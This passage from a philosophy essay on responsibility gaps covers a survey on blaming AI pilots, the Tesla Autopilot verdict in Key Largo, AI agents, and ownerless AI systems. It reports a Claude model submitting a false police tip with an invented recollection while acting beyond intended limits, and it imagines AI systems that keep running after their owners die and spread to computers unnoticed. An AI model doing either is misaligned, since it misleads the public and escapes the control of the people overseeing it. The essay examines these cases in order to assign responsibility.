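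Evans, Robbins and Bryson also make the political point that the person who chooses the ends may have different interests from the person who deals with the machine. An AI "co-worker" will probably belong to the employer, so they regard AI in the workplace mainly as an extension of capital rather than labour. A passenger who thinks of her car as a partner may similarly forget that it also serves the company that updates it. Nyholm asks whose preferences the car follows, but only to find out who is responsible for its behaviour.

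### Which gap, and does it matter?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued that the debate had run several problems together. They distinguished four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* exists if nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrong, such as an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists if people cannot explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that she made with the help of AI.
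- A *public accountability gap* exists if citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software behind its decision.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists if the people who design or use AI are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it.

Nyholm's paper is mostly about culpability. Even if he is right about that, the person we blame for a crash may not know why the car did what it did, and so may be unable to give the victim's family the explanation they want. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticised two extremes. "Fatalists" such as Matthias and Sparrow regard the responsibility gap as new and intractable, while "deflationists" such as Simpson and Müller think it is neither new nor a problem. Nyholm is nearer to the deflationists, but he allows that robots outside human control could create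 real gaps.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asked when responsibility gaps are supposed to occur. He defined a responsibility gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does *because* the system is autonomous. An engineer who sends out an unpredictable vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is plainly to blame if it injures someone, so a machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice. For a gap to exist, there would have to be some conduct that is blameworthy when it leads an ordinary machine to cause harm but innocent when the machine is autonomous. He found that believers in responsibility gaps had not described any such conduct.

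Königs sets aside the problem of many hands because it also arises without autonomous machines. By his definition, de Jong's scattered suppliers do not create a responsibility gap, even if all of them escape blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do count such cases, pointing out that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in culpability before AI did, and that AI adds participants and opacity. The disagreement is partly about how to define a responsibility gap, since a victim who cannot find anyone to blame is no better off when the cause is organisational.

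Königs also doubted that responsibility gaps would do much harm if they occurred, because people could still be blamed and punished for carelessness and so would still have reason to be careful. Sparrow had argued that respect for the enemy requires someone to answer for each killing. Königs thought that an army could show respect in other ways, such as by building monuments, and that saving even one life matters more. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replied that it makes no sense to speak of a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved.

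Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, denied that responsibility gaps exist. They argued that when a machine causes harm, either the harm is blameless or someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) explained indirect blame with the example of a drunk who cannot control what he is doing but could have prevented it while sober. They treated the complexity of machines and organisations as an obstacle to finding out who is to blame. If they are right, the problem de Jong identified makes harm harder to investigate but does not create a responsibility gap.

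Hindriks and Veluwenkamp were worried about a "control gap". A machine has one when its causal control over what it does falls short of the control that a morally competent agent would have and that the machine ought to emulate. Such a machine exposes people to an unacceptable risk. Their 2024 paper suggests several remedies, including meaningful human control and better safety engineering. Nyholm, by contrast, uses control mainly to identify which people are responsible. A car could still have a control gap even if its owner and manufacturer both accepted full responsibility for it, and in that case it should not be on the road.

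## An experiment, a jury verdict and AI agents, 2024–2026

Nyholm supports several of his verdicts by appealing to our intuitions. He thinks it is clear, for example, that we would hold the adult responsible for the bank robbery. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) collected people's intuitions about a similar pair, a general and the pilot he sends into battle.

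### Whom people blame for a machine's war crime

Kneer and Christen adapted Sparrow's case of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. In their version, General Smith sends a plane to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others read that it was EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions. Everyone rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7. They rated causal responsibility before moral responsibility, to avoid confusing the two. The study excluded people who were inattentive, answered too quickly or were not native speakers, which left 307 participants: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

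Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI, but they held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany (0.8 is conventionally considered large). They also held the general more responsible if he had sent the AI, by 0.58, 0.70 and 0.73 standard deviations respectively. In the United States and Germany, his average responsibility rating was clearly above the midpoint of the scale only in the AI version, while in Japan it was above the midpoint in both versions.

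When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human pair and the mixed pair. Some responsibility seems to have moved from the pilot to the general, although an experiment of this size could miss a small overall loss. (A later sentence in the paper, on which people partly excuse a commander who works with an AI, does not fit these results.)

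This is roughly what one would expect on Nyholm's view, and Kneer and Christen mention that he might take such a finding as support. Two other results fit his view less well. Participants held the general who sent the AI less responsible than the human pilot in the other version of the story. They also blamed the AI, whose average rating was above the midpoint overall, though not significantly so in Japan. Nyholm thinks that a machine of this kind cannot be responsible at all.

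The experiment also did not test whether people see the general and the AI as acting together. Köhler, who thinks we use such machines as we use horses and dogs, would also expect people to blame the general more when his pilot is a machine. The shift in blame may depend on the situation, too. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues (2022) in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine rather than a human.

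Lay judgments can show that a philosopher is wrong about what people find intuitive, and they can support Danaher's premise that people look for someone to blame, but they cannot show that the general deserves blame. Nearly everyone in this debate believes the participants were wrong about the AI, so the participants may have been wrong about the general too. Perhaps they wanted a culprit, found it unsatisfying to blame a machine and blamed the nearest human instead. Anyone defending their verdict would have to point to something the general did, such as choosing a weapon he could not predict.

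### The crash in Key Largo

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to divide responsibility for a crash between a car's driver and its maker, a task de Jong thought very difficult. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts, most of which both sides accepted.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system limited its own speed to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and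 severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Nyholm's five questions for locating responsibility point to more than one party. McGee's job was to supervise the car, and he was the person who could have stopped it. He later accepted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. But the car was following both McGee's preferences and Tesla's, since McGee chose the speed and Tesla's software steered. Tesla had also chosen to let drivers turn on Autopilot there, although it stated in its manual that Autosteer, the steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads.

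Whether McGee or Tesla was better placed to observe the car depends on the period. On the day of the crash, McGee only had to look up. But Tesla had records from the three months he had owned the car, during which he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. It also understood the system better than he did. McGee knew the car would not stop at stop signs, but he believed it would stop for a parked car.

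De Jong's objection therefore applies even to a crash with only two main candidates for responsibility. Nyholm's questions pick out both McGee and Tesla but provide no way to weigh one against the other. Still, nobody looking at these facts would say that no human was responsible, so if a responsibility gap requires that, there was none here.

The jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million against Tesla. This was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

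The plaintiffs' case concerned what Tesla had left out of the car. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features they said it should have had: a block on using Autopilot in places like Card Sound Road, a camera to monitor the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Nyholm's questions do not directly address such omissions. Köhler's account of a dog trainer's duties fits them better. A trainer who heard that a handler had lost control 23 times in three months would have a reason to step in.

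The percentages are findings of legal fault, not measurements of moral responsibility. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that if an injured driver had sued Tesla and the jury had divided the fault in the same way, Tesla would have owed him nothing in most states for the same conduct.

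Punitive damages are closer to moral blame. Tesla argued that it owed none because it had not shown "reckless disregard for human life". The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that such damages exist to punish wrongdoing and that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible. Danaher had feared that an angry public would punish someone who did not deserve it. Whether the jury did so here depends on what Tesla knew about drivers like McGee and how easily it could have stopped them.

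Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated in July, lists the appeal as pending. In its brief, the Chamber argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a car built to brake for objects outside its lane might also brake for objects that aren't there. It adds that Florida law does not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer whose product meets industry standards. If the court accepts this last argument, Tesla will not have to pay punitive damages, but it may still have been to blame, since a whole industry can have careless standards.

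### Agents that work for users and developers

Autopilot needs a driver who watches the road all the time, so the Key Largo crash is a poor guide to machines that work for hours by themselves, as many AI agents now do. These agents are usually built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) extended Nyholm's account to such agents in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, which received funding from OpenAI.

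They used the bank robbery to distinguish four levels of responsibility. Someone who has a seizure and crashes a car into the bank, giving a robber his chance, is only *causally* responsible. If a child helps the robber because it thinks they are playing a game, the action is *attributable* to the child. A child who knows they are trying to get the money is *answerable*, because it can give the reason for what it did. Only someone who also understands why robbery is wrong, as the adult does, is *accountable*. Clatterbuck and colleagues placed language models in Nyholm's third grade, supervised and deferential agency, and thought them answerable at most. They did not expect accountable AI agents soon.

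The accountable parties therefore have to be people. Clatterbuck and colleagues followed Nyholm in assigning responsibility to both users and developers. They added that developers partly decide how that responsibility is divided, because they decide how much each party must supervise the agent and whose attitude to risk it will follow. Suppose an AI travel assistant books a tight connection and its user misses her flight. She has little reason to complain if she picked the most daring assistant from a menu, but much more if the developer gave every user the same daring assistant without saying so.

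However, a company cannot get rid of responsibility simply by leaving a task to a machine. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that made Air Canada honour a refund its chatbot had wrongly promised. The tribunal ruled this way because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The ruling rests on a duty of care and does not require that the airline and the chatbot were acting together.

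Language models also make it harder to defend Nyholm's claim that machines lack responsible agency. He argued that cars lacked it because they could not discuss the reasons for and against what they did. A language model can produce such a discussion. If a user objects to an email it has sent, it may defend the wording or apologise and write a better one. Clatterbuck and colleagues found it implausible that these systems understand their reasons in the relevant way, and they may be right. But Nyholm chose to classify agents by the functions they can perform, so he would have to explain what a machine still lacks when it performs this function. Even if an AI agent did qualify as responsible, its user and developer would not automatically be excused, just as an adult who recruits another adult to rob a bank is still responsible for the robbery.

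Good outcomes raise a separate difficulty, which Nyholm took up in a 2025 chapter on the asymmetry of praise and blame. Someone who starts and supervises a machine's work may be responsible for its failures without earning much credit for its successes, because carelessness can be enough for blame while praise usually requires skill or effort. Suppose someone tells an agent to write a program, checks on it now and then, and finds an excellent program in the morning. Few people would praise her as they would praise a programmer who had written it herself, but people might well blame her if the program had wiped a customer's files.

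### A false tip to the police

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on actions by its models that it had not intended. In one case, described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description of the killer.

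The police flagged the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, and that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to the report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model had been told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

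Nyholm's paper is about cars and military robots, so applying it to this case extends his argument. Anthropic clearly started the activity, although it let the model choose each task. It is less clear that Anthropic supervised the model. If supervising a machine only requires being able to stop it, then Anthropic did, but by that standard anyone who owns a machine with an off switch supervises it. If supervision requires keeping an eye on the work, as Nyholm's parent does while the child rakes leaves, then nobody supervised this tip in time to prevent it. By this stricter standard, the model was not in a supervised collaboration when it wrote to the police, and Nyholm's argument would not show that Anthropic was responsible.

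Yet Anthropic surely was responsible. It sent a model to real websites and told it to find things to do there, and it could have foreseen that the model would fill in forms. This explanation is based on foresight and the chance to take precautions, and it applies whether or not anyone was watching.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer an account of supervision that suits such cases better in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. If she approved every message, she would lose the time she hoped to save, but if she only reviewed general patterns, she could miss a serious breach of confidence. They propose that she do much of her supervising beforehand, by giving the agent rules, values and conditions under which it must refer a matter to her, and that she afterwards inspect what it did and revise the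 rules. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's rules had a gap and its inspection was slow.

Baum and colleagues also argue that someone who sends out an agent must answer for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. This seems right if answering means explaining what happened and what will change. Anthropic owed the police such an explanation, and it has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. But someone who has taken every reasonable precaution may owe an explanation without deserving blame, so the proposal does not fill a gap in culpability.

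The case also illustrates the point of Herman Veluwenkamp's 2025 proposal to separate epistemic responsibility gaps from control misalignments. Once Anthropic had come forward, there was little doubt about which company was responsible, but Anthropic did not have the control over its model that it should have had. Using a single term for both problems makes it easy to assume that solving one solves the other.

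### AI systems without owners

The Philadelphia police had a company to complain to, but with some AI agents there may be no one. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes harm years later. People can also hide their control of an agent behind shell companies or decentralised networks, so they expect cases without an identifiable owner to become common.

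Such a system resembles Nyholm's robot that materialises out of nowhere, since nobody may be in charge of it when it acts, but it once had an owner. If he could have foreseen that it would keep running after his death and did not arrange for it to be shut down, he is to blame for what it does, even though nobody can now punish him or make him pay compensation. The case would be a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described only if the owner and everyone else involved had taken reasonable care.

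Leibo and colleagues mainly address the practical problem of finding someone or something to hold to account. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can confer, in whole or in part, where this is useful. Their model is maritime law, which allows a court to arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owners do not appear. A court might similarly seize an AI system's funds or shut down its software. As with a ship, nobody would have to believe that the system deserved this. The victim might receive compensation, but Danaher's retribution gap would remain for anyone who wanted a guilty party to suffer.

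A simpler rule would require every AI system to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues reply that sponsors can die or disappear, and that others may say they neither controlled nor foresaw what the system did. A legislature could deal with the second problem by making sponsors pay for the harm whether or not they were at fault.

The first problem is harder, but a system with no sponsor still runs on computers that somebody owns. If we ask, as Nyholm does, who is able to stop the machine, the answer would be the company that rents out the servers, at least once it knows what the system is doing. This would not help if the system had spread to thousands of computers whose owners did not know it was there. Those owners would be in much the same position as the people on Nyholm's battlefield when the robot appears.
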